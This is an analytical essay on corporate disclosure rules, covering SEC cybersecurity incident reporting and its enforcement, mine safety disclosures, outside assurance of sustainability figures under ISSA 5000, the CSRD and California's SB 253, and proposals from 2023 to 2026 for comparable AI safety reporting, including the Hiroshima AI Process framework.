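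Few companies seem to have used this to delay reporting. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the first year by the law firm Debevoise, found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and reporting it, and nearly half of the companies filed within four. These figures cover only companies that filed, so they don't show whether others took months to decide or wrongly concluded that they had nothing to report.

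The report has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely impact. A company that doesn't yet know some of this has to say so and amend the report within four business days of finding out. Half of the companies in Debevoise's review filed at least one amendment. One of them first blamed its attack on a foreign state and later corrected this to a criminal group.

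A company can delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. To get this determination, the company has to contact the FBI or another agency promptly and describe the incident, usually while its staff are still trying to understand it.

The second part is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. Item 106 requires a company to describe in its annual report, Form 10-K, how it assesses, identifies and manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them and what role its managers play. It does not require good security. A company with no process for managing these risks could comply by saying so, though few would want to disclose that.

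Both parts depend on the definition of "cybersecurity incident", which covers an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. These include systems the company uses but doesn't own, so a breach at a cloud provider can count. The definition generally excludes harm that a company's product does on other people's systems. Some researchers have proposed a separate item for AI incidents.

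### Would a reasonable investor care?

The SEC applied securities law's existing general test of materiality to cyberattacks. The Supreme Court set that test in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 case about what a company had to tell its shareholders before a vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available" (quoted in Block, 2025, *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*). The Court rejected a looser test that would have counted anything an investor might find important, because it feared that companies worried about liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

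The test is harder to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. For example, after a cyberattack, a company worth $10 billion might be certain to pay $20 million for clean-up and face a 5% chance of a regulatory order that would cost it $2 billion. The order's expected cost is $100 million, five times the clean-up bill, so the company could not ignore it just because it was unlikely. The Court did not set a probability above which a risk becomes material.

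AT&T had to apply this test in 2024, after hackers stole records of phone calls and text messages for nearly all of its customers. It learned of the theft in April but did not file under Item 1.05 until July 12, twelve weeks later, because the Justice Department twice allowed it to delay disclosure. According to Debevoise, AT&T said it had "not yet determined" whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances.

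There was a good case for calling the theft material, even though the financial cost alone might well have been immaterial. AT&T's annual revenue is over $120 billion, so even a cost of $500 million would have been about 0.4% of it. But the SEC expects companies to consider other kinds of harm too. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, lists damage to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and possible lawsuits and investigations. A phone company that loses records on almost every customer can expect at least some of these.

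The SEC's staff still questioned the filing. They asked why AT&T had used Item 1.05 before deciding whether the incident was material, and told the company to describe any material legal, regulatory, reputational, operational or competitive effects. AT&T replied that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose. The staff rejected this argument in a letter that Debevoise calls "uncharacteristically lengthy".

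AT&T's argument has some merit, because the Supreme Court's test is about how important information is and does not mention effects on the company. Gerding himself accepts that an incident can be so significant that a company judges it material before knowing its impact. But the staff's position was also reasonable. If investors would care about the theft, they must expect it to lead to something, and the company could at least name that.

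### Reports of incidents that were not material

Many companies, including AT&T, used Item 1.05 without having found anything material. V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, filed one of the first reports, about a cyberattack, on December 15, 2023, three days before the rule took effect. It had not determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. SEC staff asked for more information, and V.F. amended the report in January, adding details of the incident but no additional material impacts.

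These companies were probably being careful, since reporting too much risked only a letter from SEC staff, while wrongly staying silent risked a penalty. But investors could no longer assume that a report under Item 1.05 meant a serious incident.

Gerding addressed this in his statement of May 21, 2024. He said companies that wanted to report an immaterial incident, or one they were still assessing, should use another item, such as the voluntary Item 8.01 ("other events"). If they later found that the incident was material, they would have four business days to file again under Item 1.05. The staff statement had no legal force, but Debevoise's counts show that the filings changed quickly.

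| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Of these, reported a material impact at once | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2023 to the statement | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

The Item 8.01 counts start in January 2024. Companies disclosed about five incidents a month both before and after the statement. Gerding had been anxious to avoid discouraging disclosure, and the statement does not seem to have done so. It mostly moved reports from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01, and those that remained under Item 1.05 were more likely to describe real damage.

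Companies still have difficulty with the boundary between Item 8.01 and Item 1.05. Three of those in the table first reported under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05. One of them decided that the attack had a material impact on its business operations but not on its overall finances. Another reported no material financial impact even in its second filing, but warned of possible lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and changes in customer behaviour.

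Reports under Item 1.05 remain rare. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial dataset from edgar.tools, listed 71 incidents from 48 companies between December 2023 and June 2026. By comparison, 9,669 organisations filed a Form 8-K between January 2022 and June 2026, according to *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026). Some of those are trusts or other bodies without listed shares, but even so, only a tiny fraction of companies has reported a material attack.

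The reports also tend to be short. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found some improvement, with companies giving more information about the systems and data involved, particularly under Item 1.05.

### Liability in place of an audit

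Nobody outside the company has to confirm that its report under Item 1.05 is accurate or that its yearly description under Item 106 matches its practices. Instead, companies can face penalties or lawsuits for false or misleading statements. Shareholders can sue over these reports because companies formally file them with the SEC. A company that uses a report in selling new shares can be liable even for an honest mistake.

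The SEC also requires companies to have disclosure controls, which are procedures to make sure that the people who write the filings learn what they need to know. In December 2024, Flagstar, an American bank, paid $3.5 million over both its statements and its controls, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. After an attack in January 2021, it had told investors that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". The SEC found that Flagstar had learned the day before making this statement that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. It also found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify who should judge whether an incident was material, or how.

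Two months earlier, four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, had paid a total of about $7 million to settle similar charges. All four had been victims of a 2020 attack in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. The SEC accused them of playing down the consequences. Unisys paid the most, $4 million. It had described cyber risks to investors as hypothetical even though it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of its data.

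The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself largely failed. Besides accusing the company of misleading investors, the SEC argued that its weak security broke a law on internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He held that the law concerns the accuracy of financial information, so the SEC could not use it to regulate cybersecurity. The surviving claim concerned how SolarWinds had described its security on its website. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Ilona Cohen of the security firm HackerOne told Bloomberg Government that the SEC was stepping back from being a "cyber auditor", but not from enforcing accurate disclosure.

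All of these cases concerned statements made before the 2023 rule. By February 2025 the SEC had not brought any cases under the rule itself, according to Debevoise.

As a substitute for outside checks, liability costs an honest company much less than an audit of every report would, and the threat reaches companies the SEC never investigates. But it works slowly. Flagstar's penalty came almost four years after its misleading report. Liability also deters false statements more than it deters silence, since a company that wrongly decides an attack is immaterial may make no public statement that anyone could challenge. And the strength of the threat depends on who runs the SEC. Cybersecurity lawyers told Bloomberg Government that they expected less aggressive enforcement under Paul Atkins, its chairman since April 2025.

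### The banks' campaign against the rules

Opposition to the rules began before they took effect. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who voted against them in 2023, argued, among other things, that the SEC was exceeding its authority and singling out one risk among many. That November, members of Congress introduced a resolution to cancel the rules, but it failed. After the SEC gained a Republican majority in 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned it on May 22 to abolish Item 1.05, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

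In January 2026 Atkins invited suggestions for simplifying all of Regulation S-K. He complained of an "avalanche of immaterial information", a phrase much like one the Supreme Court used in 1976. The same associations replied in April with SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), which asked the SEC to abolish Item 106 as well. SIFMA, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers.

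Their most serious objection is that publicity can help attackers. A company may have to announce an attack while its staff are still trying to stop it, which shows other criminals where to look. Criminals have also used the rule to pressure victims. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack. Banks already report incidents confidentially to the government under at least ten federal requirements. The associations argue that these reports do more for security because agencies can warn other firms before the attackers learn they have been detected.

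This is a strong argument against requiring too much detail, but a weaker one against having any deadline. The time limit starts only when a company judges the incident material, and there is a procedure for delaying disclosure, although the associations call it too narrow and complicated. Companies can also still share information privately. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* describes how Gerding issued a second statement in June 2024 to dispel the idea that the rules might prevent this. Banks also have unusually many supervisors to report to in confidence, far more than a clothing company such as V.F. has.

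The associations also point out that reports under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while companies have filed about 50 under Item 8.01 since Gerding's statement. They take this as evidence that companies can manage without Item 1.05. But Gerding had asked companies to move immaterial incidents to Item 8.01, so the shift is weak evidence of how they would handle a material attack if the mandatory item were removed.

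The associations are more persuasive on Item 106. They report that companies copy their peers, so the yearly descriptions have converged on similar accounts of committees, frameworks and reporting lines, despite the SEC's 2018 warning against generic text. Investors learn little from these accounts, although the associations add that attackers could still use the details, for example to impersonate a named officer. It is hard to see how the descriptions as a whole could be both too generic for investors and dangerously specific. Some details, such as a security officer's name, could be both, and the SEC could remove those without abolishing the rest.

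If the SEC keeps the rules, the associations want it to limit the definition of an incident to events that cause actual harm. The current definition also covers events that only "jeopardize" a system. If a company finds that intruders had access to its payroll system for a month but can't tell whether they copied anything, the event clearly meets the current definition, but the company could argue that it had no incident to report under the proposed one.

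The argument that the rules help investors rests mainly on timing and comparability. Without Item 1.05, companies would still have to disclose material attacks in their periodic reports, but they would have more freedom to wait. This could soon matter more, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) gives the proposal a fair chance of adoption. If the SEC adopted it and also abolished Item 1.05, a company attacked in early April might have no report due until mid-August, though other duties, such as those that apply when a company sells shares, could force it to disclose sooner.

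There is some evidence that investors use the information. Block examined 54 filings under Item 1.05 and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%.

The overall result is what one would expect, but Block did not subtract movements in the wider market. He also counted several filings by the same company as separate incidents, and some of them were probably updates on one attack. The difference between small and large companies is even less reliable, because he appears to have sorted them by market value at the time he collected the data. A company whose shares had collapsed after an attack would therefore have been more likely to count as small.

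As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to its cybersecurity rules. To abolish them, it would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain why it no longer accepted its earlier findings. Haughey's list of the SEC's proposals and plans, as of September, included none specifically about cybersecurity. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend several items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106. Item 106 would be most at risk in a broader disclosure proposal that is still to come. Uyeda has already suggested simplifying the item to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies" over their policies, according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

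### Mine owners and their safety records

Uyeda's objection assumes that disclosure requirements can change what companies do. The best evidence for this from SEC filings comes from mining. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their filings. Quarterly and annual reports had to list serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine, the owner had to file a Form 8-K within four business days.

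The government already published each mine's safety record online, so the new law made almost no new information public. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and colleagues (2017) could therefore isolate the effect of putting the information in front of investors. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law, using the same difference-in-differences method that Downar and colleagues used to study British emissions reporting.

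Relative to the other mines, those with SEC-reporting owners had 11% fewer citations for safety violations and 13% fewer injuries. Their labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that they became safer by working a little more slowly or carefully. The economists also found signs that stock-market investors' reactions contributed to the improvement in safety.

The two safety results support each other. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a fall in injuries alone might have meant that they were hiding more of them, but government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by a similar amount. Disclosure may still not explain the improvement, because the Upper Big Branch mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed owners may have become more careful after seeing what happened to it.

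Item 1.05 may not have a similar effect on cybersecurity. Mine owners had little say in most of what they disclosed because federal inspectors decided what was a violation, and investors could compare the counts between mines. Under Item 1.05, a company decides whether an attack is material, and no government inspector keeps a public list of the attacks that companies leave out.

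## How sustainability figures came to be checked by outsiders

Emissions figures get more outside scrutiny than companies' reports to the SEC about cyberattacks. Most very large companies now pay an outside firm for assurance on at least some of their sustainability information, often though no law requires it. They mostly buy limited assurance, the lower of the two levels.

### Checking a haulage firm's diesel

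Suppose a haulage firm reports that its lorries burned 5 million litres of diesel last year. At 2.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, that makes 13,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions. The firm hires a practitioner to check the figure.

They first agree on the criteria, meaning the rules the figure has to follow. Here these would probably be the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules and the firm's own choices under them, such as which boundary it uses. The newest international standard for this work is ISSA 5000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). It lets practitioners presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised organisation with a transparent process. If a company writes its own criteria, the practitioner has to judge whether they are suitable. The criteria should produce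 information that is "relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, and understandable", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote the standard.

The practitioner then decides how large an error would have to be to matter to readers, say 5% or 650 tonnes, and looks for places where an error that large could occur. For example, a clerk might have entered gallons as litres, or a depot might have sent no data.

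Imagine that the firm did forget a depot, which burned 300,000 litres and so emitted 780 tonnes. One quick test is to compare the reported fuel with the distance driven. If the lorries covered 16 million kilometres and typically burn 33 litres per 100 kilometres, they should have used about 5.28 million litres, nearly 6% more than the firm reported. The practitioner would probably ask about the gap, but a manager could plausibly attribute it to newer engines or lighter loads. A more thorough test would reveal the missing depot by tracing deliveries from the fuel supplier's own list into the firm's records.

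The practitioner adds up the errors and asks the firm to correct them. If the firm does, it gets a clean conclusion. If it refuses, the practitioner can issue a qualified conclusion, which accepts the report except for a stated problem, or an adverse conclusion, which rejects the report. A practitioner who can't get enough evidence can decline to reach a conclusion.

### What the two levels promise

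The two diesel tests roughly match the two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, practitioners mainly ask questions and make comparisons, like the one between diesel and distance. For reasonable assurance, they also inspect documents, confirm facts with outsiders and redo calculations, as Ciferi's *Side-by-side comparison* describes. This is only a rule of thumb, because practitioners choose their own tests.

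Reasonable assurance also requires a more detailed assessment of risk. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers how likely the diesel figure as a whole is to be wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must separately consider each claim the figure implies, such as that it includes every depot and uses the right units. Considering completeness separately makes the practitioner more likely to look for a missing depot.

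IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) words the conclusions for limited and reasonable assurance differently. For limited assurance, the practitioner states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report is not fairly presented. Reasonable assurance requires a positive opinion that the report is fairly presented. A practitioner who accepted the manager's story about newer engines could truthfully sign the limited assurance conclusion, even though the total was 780 tonnes short.

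Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and is equivalent to an audit of financial statements. Limited assurance is equivalent to a review, a lighter check that accountants also perform on financial statements. ISSA 5000 sets a low minimum for limited assurance, requiring that the work be likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The amount of work behind a limited assurance report can therefore vary widely, so practitioners have to summarise in the report what they did, though few readers are likely to study the summary.

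Neither level of assurance makes two companies' figures comparable. The model reports for both levels can include a warning that companies may estimate Scope 3 emissions by "different, but acceptable, methods".

### From ISAE 3000 to ISSA 5000

ISAE 3000, the oldest of the three relevant international standards, sets general requirements for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. Practitioners have used it for figures ranging from injury rates to water use. ISAE 3410 added specific requirements for greenhouse gas statements.

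The IAASB issued ISSA 5000 in November 2024 to cover all sustainability information, including emissions. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, it will first apply to 2027 figures. The board is withdrawing ISAE 3410 from the same date, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). ISAE 3000 remains in force for other subjects. Each country decides whether and when to adopt the new standard, and Malaysia has chosen the international date.

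### Europe requires assurance, then narrows the duty

The IAASB can't make any company buy assurance, but the European Union required it in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). The directive required limited assurance from the start and provided for a possible move to reasonable assurance later. The first large companies reported under it in 2025, on their 2024 results.

Many in the accountancy profession considered that second step essential. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2023) called a requirement for reasonable assurance "a necessary final step". Its members would also have earned more from the extra work, which reporting companies would have had to pay for. By 2025, however, the EU was more worried about the cost to those companies.

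In 2025, the EU postponed some of the reporting duties through a "stop-the-clock" directive. A second directive, Omnibus I, entered into force on March 18, 2026 (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). For EU companies, the CSRD now covers only those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, according to Particle News' *EU Omnibus Directive Takes Effect March 18, Scaling Back CSRD and CSDDD*. These companies still need assurance, but it will stay at the limited level (Arthur Cox, *Omnibus I Directive Published*).

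The EU required assurance before it had a common assurance standard. The European Commission has until July 1, 2027 to adopt one, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

The law still produced many checked reports. EFRAG (2026), which advises the Commission on reporting standards, drew on 905 assured statements for the 2025 financial year. The EU mainly gave up the prospect of deeper checks, and of any compulsory checks at many smaller companies.

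### California's first year

California's SB 253 applies to American companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The law requires an independent third party to assure their emissions figures, at first only at the limited level. The table shows the assurance timetable, based on Ramboll's *Decarbonise for net zero* and Terrascope's *SB 253 compliance roadmap*.

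| Reports due | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First reports, no assurance needed | Nothing due |
| From 2027 | Limited assurance | Reports without assurance |
| From 2030 | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |

California's Air Resources Board moved the first deadline from August to November 10, 2026. Its regulation took effect only on October 12 (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026). The board had also promised not to penalise companies that acted in good faith in the first year (BDO, *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261*). Companies could therefore practise before anyone checked their figures, but readers can't assume that an outsider has checked the first reports.

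The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court made the rest of the timetable uncertain. Business groups had argued that the law violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to publish their emissions. The court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand for now because they require factual information about a company's own operations. It also credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under such rules, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports.

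The court held that the Scope 3 requirement was probably unconstitutional. This was partly because companies have to collect Scope 3 figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. If it can't, the move to reasonable assurance in 2030 probably won't happen either. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still argue the full case.

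### Who buys assurance

Each year IFAC and two other accountancy bodies survey the reports of 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. Of the companies that reported sustainability information for 2024, 75% obtained assurance on at least some of it, according to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026) gives more of the survey's results, including those for the 100 largest American companies.

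| Results for 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies with some assurance | 75% | 88% |
| Assurance at the limited level | 83% | 99% |
| Assurance reports issued by audit firms | 59% | 32% |

The worldwide share was only 51% in 2019. Much of the latest year's small increase came from new legal requirements in Turkey and India, but most of the earlier growth happened while assurance was largely voluntary. A higher than average share of American companies obtained assurance, even though they had no federal requirement to do so. Almost all of them chose the limited level, which suggests that without legal requirements, checks can be common but rarely thorough.

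A company that pays someone to check one emissions figure counts toward the 75% the same as one that has its whole report checked. In the 2023 data, nearly all companies with assurance had at least their greenhouse gas figures checked, but only 58% had any governance information checked, according to IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025).

### Does it make the figures better?

IFAC's surveys count assurance reports but don't test whether assured figures are more accurate than unassured ones. This is hard to test because careful companies may be more likely to buy assurance, so their figures might have been more accurate anyway. Also, when an assurance practitioner persuades a company to fix an error before publication, outsiders never see the error.

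IFAC found that only four of 1,219 assurance reports for 2023 had a qualified or otherwise modified conclusion. This could be because practitioners catch most errors and companies correct them in time, or because the checks are light and miss most errors. Klaaßen and Stoll found that technology companies left out about half of their emissions, which is a reason for caution about the first explanation, although a company that openly omits an optional category can still get a clean conclusion.

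A convincing test of assurance would need a second source, such as the tax records that exposed the gap in Britain's R&D statistics. Researchers could compare assured and unassured companies' reports with the emissions their plants record in the EU's carbon trading system. Until someone does this well, it seems reasonable to believe that assurance catches some careless mistakes, but not that an assured figure is necessarily close to the truth.

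### The company pays the checker

The company chooses and pays the practitioner, and can hire someone else the next year. A practitioner may lose the client by issuing an adverse conclusion, but usually faces no consequences for missing an error. The incentive to avoid adverse conclusions can be stronger when the same firm also audits the company's accounts, because it has more income to lose. In 2023, 76% of the companies that used an audit firm to check their sustainability figures used the one that audited their accounts. One advantage of doing so is that the auditor already knows the company's records.

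Accountants argue that they have more to lose than one client. The independence rules in their international ethics code are meant to stop them from checking their own work or holding a financial interest in the client. Their firms must have quality control systems, and a licensed accountant who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. People from any profession can use ISSA 5000, but they must follow the accountants' ethics and quality rules or others at least as demanding.

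Many providers don't currently mention such rules. Among the 2023 reports that used ISAE 3000, 98% of those from audit firms cited the ethics code or an equivalent, compared with 24% of those from other providers, such as engineering and certification companies. Most of the other providers' reports didn't use ISAE 3000. Some of these providers may be independent, but readers have less evidence of it.

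This is decent evidence that audit firms follow a common set of rules, but it doesn't show that they are tougher on their clients. All four modified conclusions in 2023 came from other providers. Four cases are too few to rank the two groups, and audit firms may be better at getting errors corrected. Licensing didn't prevent scandals in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it approved Enron's accounts. Independence rules probably reduce the conflict of interest, but they don't remove it while the company picks and pays its checker.

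### What assurance needs to work

Even a fully independent practitioner needs stable criteria. If the Greenhouse Gas Protocol removes the equity share method, as its working draft proposes, companies that use it will have to redraw their reporting boundaries. Unless they also recalculate earlier years, a practitioner could approve each year's figure even though the figures could not be compared to show a trend. Criteria that a company writes for itself are even less stable, because the company can change them whenever the result is inconvenient.

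The practitioner must also be able to trace the published figure back to records. This is easy for the haulage firm's diesel, because the supplier has its own list of deliveries, but it is often impossible for Scope 3 emissions. If a retailer estimates the emissions from its cotton by multiplying its spending by an industry average, a practitioner can check the spending and the multiplication, but no invoice shows what the farms emitted. Even so, 76% of the companies in IFAC's survey that disclosed Scope 3 emissions for 2023 bought assurance on them. This assurance shows that the company followed its method, which is less than many readers probably assume.

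Finally, whoever checks the figures has to be competent to judge the evidence. ISSA 5000 distinguishes skill in assurance, such as planning tests and weighing evidence, from expertise in the subject. An accountant can confirm that a gas company added up its methane leaks correctly, but it may take an engineer to notice that the sensors were in the wrong places. Accountancy firms can hire engineers, and engineering firms can learn assurance. People checking sustainability figures could also use the ethics code, quality rules and licensing bodies that accountants had already built for financial audits.

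## Proposals to apply these rules to AI, 2023 to 2026

The accounting profession also inspired an early proposal for AI disclosure. In June 2023 the technology publisher O'Reilly (2023) argued in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* that AI regulation should begin with compulsory disclosure. Others have since proposed extending sustainability standards and SEC filings to AI, and the G7 countries have set up a voluntary reporting scheme. None of these would yet give readers a figure for AI safety effort that is comparable between developers, though some come closer than others.

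### Accounting principles for AI

Tim O'Reilly models his proposal on what American accountants did after the stock market crash of 1929. Their professional body proposed "generally accepted accounting principles", which mostly standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries. Congress then passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies selling shares to the public to register and to report their finances regularly in a standard format, but it left the details to the accountants.

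O'Reilly wants AI to follow a similar path. Companies that build advanced AI would agree on operating metrics, starting with the ones they already use to run and control their systems. They would report these regularly to regulators and the public, and governments would make the reports compulsory. Auditors with privileged access would check the reports, and might see some information that the public does not. Developers would also have to register their AI systems.

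In 2024 O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, to work towards "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". O'Reilly (2025) republished the accounting argument in *One Year Later* with a new foreword. According to the foreword, the project "didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to find a standard language for such a new technology. Its staff had become more interested in the logs and dashboards that companies already use to monitor their systems, and in the protocols that connect AI systems to one another.

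That setback points to a weakness in the analogy. Accountants in the 1930s could choose among established practices, and businesses roughly agreed on what a sale or a debt was. AI developers have no similar agreement on what counts as safety work. Logs can show how much compute a job used, but someone still has to decide whether the job was safety work. O'Reilly left the choice of metrics to the industry, so his plan could eventually lead to a measure of safety effort but doesn't supply one.

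### Adding AI to sustainability reports

Two months after O'Reilly's first essay, Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava proposed using a standard that was already being written. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI-Related Risk* (2023), which argues for treating AI as an ESG (environmental, social and governance) risk. Most of its eight recommendations are addressed to the ISSB. Witzel and Bhargava both worked for NuEnergy.ai, which sells software for measuring trust in AI and would probably have gained customers from such a rule.

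Under their plan, companies that develop, buy or use AI would tell investors about the financially material risks, under the ISSB's four headings. Each company would begin by stating its role, such as whether it builds AI for its own use or for others. A company that used AI lightly could add a little to its ordinary sustainability report, while one that developed AI intensively would report on it separately. Witzel and Bhargava also raised the possibility of giving AI developers their own industry standard, which would have been SASB's 78th. As with the ISSB's other standards, governments that adopted the rules would impose the duty to report.

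They drafted sample questions for developers, including what data a company chose for training and why, how much education its programmers have, and how much energy it uses to train models, which has an obvious unit. None of the questions is about how many people work on safety or how much the company spends on it.

As evidence that AI risks matter to investors, they cite a day in February 2023 when Google's shares fell by 9%, a loss of $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. This illustrates financial materiality well, but it also shows why materiality is a poor guide to danger. One wrong answer from a chatbot harms hardly anyone, and investors were presumably worried about Google's position against its competitors.

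### Confidential reports to governments and competitors

Investors are also the wrong audience for some safety information, such as evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included several Google DeepMind researchers, proposed a scheme in which developers of the most capable models would report to people who could act on the information. The subject would determine what each recipient was told.

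| Information | Governments | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, including the compute for current and planned training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations, including safeguards, monitoring and security | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join unrelated to investors or reputation. The scheme could start voluntarily, with each company paying a deposit that it got back gradually for taking part in good faith. Governments could also make the scheme compulsory, with penalties for false reports and some protection from lawsuits over what a company disclosed. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company required to hand over its safety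 test results may decide to test less rigorously.

The scheme includes near misses, which is an advantage over SEC filings because a near miss may cost the company nothing. Governments would also learn how much compute each training run used, which is part of the denominator for a measure of safety effort. The numerator would be missing, because developers would explain their safeguards without giving the staff, money or compute behind them.

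The scheme also has the boundary problem. Kolt and colleagues note that an alignment technique can be both a capability of the model and a way of reducing risk, so it isn't clear whether competitors should see it. They give examples from cybersecurity and biology but don't propose a precise definition. Their scheme uses the classification to determine who may read a document, while a measure of safety effort would use it to determine whether the work counted.

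### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies are already filing reports under one scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in May 2023. The G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December, then asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies applied it. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and publishes the answers in full on its website.

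The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. In one section, organisations describe in their own words how they advance "research and investment" related to safety, security, fairness, transparency and several other subjects. They do not have to give an amount, and the framework does not define which research counts as safety research.

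Companies could therefore comply without revealing much. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers that question only by directing readers to five sections of the company's website. Anthropic published its estimate that safety accounted for 6% of its research compute more than a year later, and not in response to the questionnaire.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 HAIP reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with accounts of particular models, and one mostly described its models. Most didn't clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Many described safety tests, but few gave figures that would show whether the tests worked.

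The researchers attribute much of this to the open questions, which also let very different organisations take part. They recommend adding quantitative measures and having companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. They expect some resistance, since a company may not want a comparison that exposes gaps in its practices. In an earlier University of Tokyo study, based on interviews with 11 of the participants, the researchers' idea of scoring the reports met with objections.

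On May 28, 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0, which has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. This should remove the confusion some companies had about which role to write about. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) emphasised simpler reporting and wider participation, especially by smaller firms. It did not mention any measure of safety staff or spending.

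Participation has widened. At the end of November 2026, the OECD website listed 60 reports, 35 of which had appeared since the start of October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea had each filed a second report, and the operator of the Paris metro had filed its first. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version, but neither had a 2026 report on the list. The list didn't name Meta or xAI, although one American organisation's name was blank, and it included no Chinese developers.

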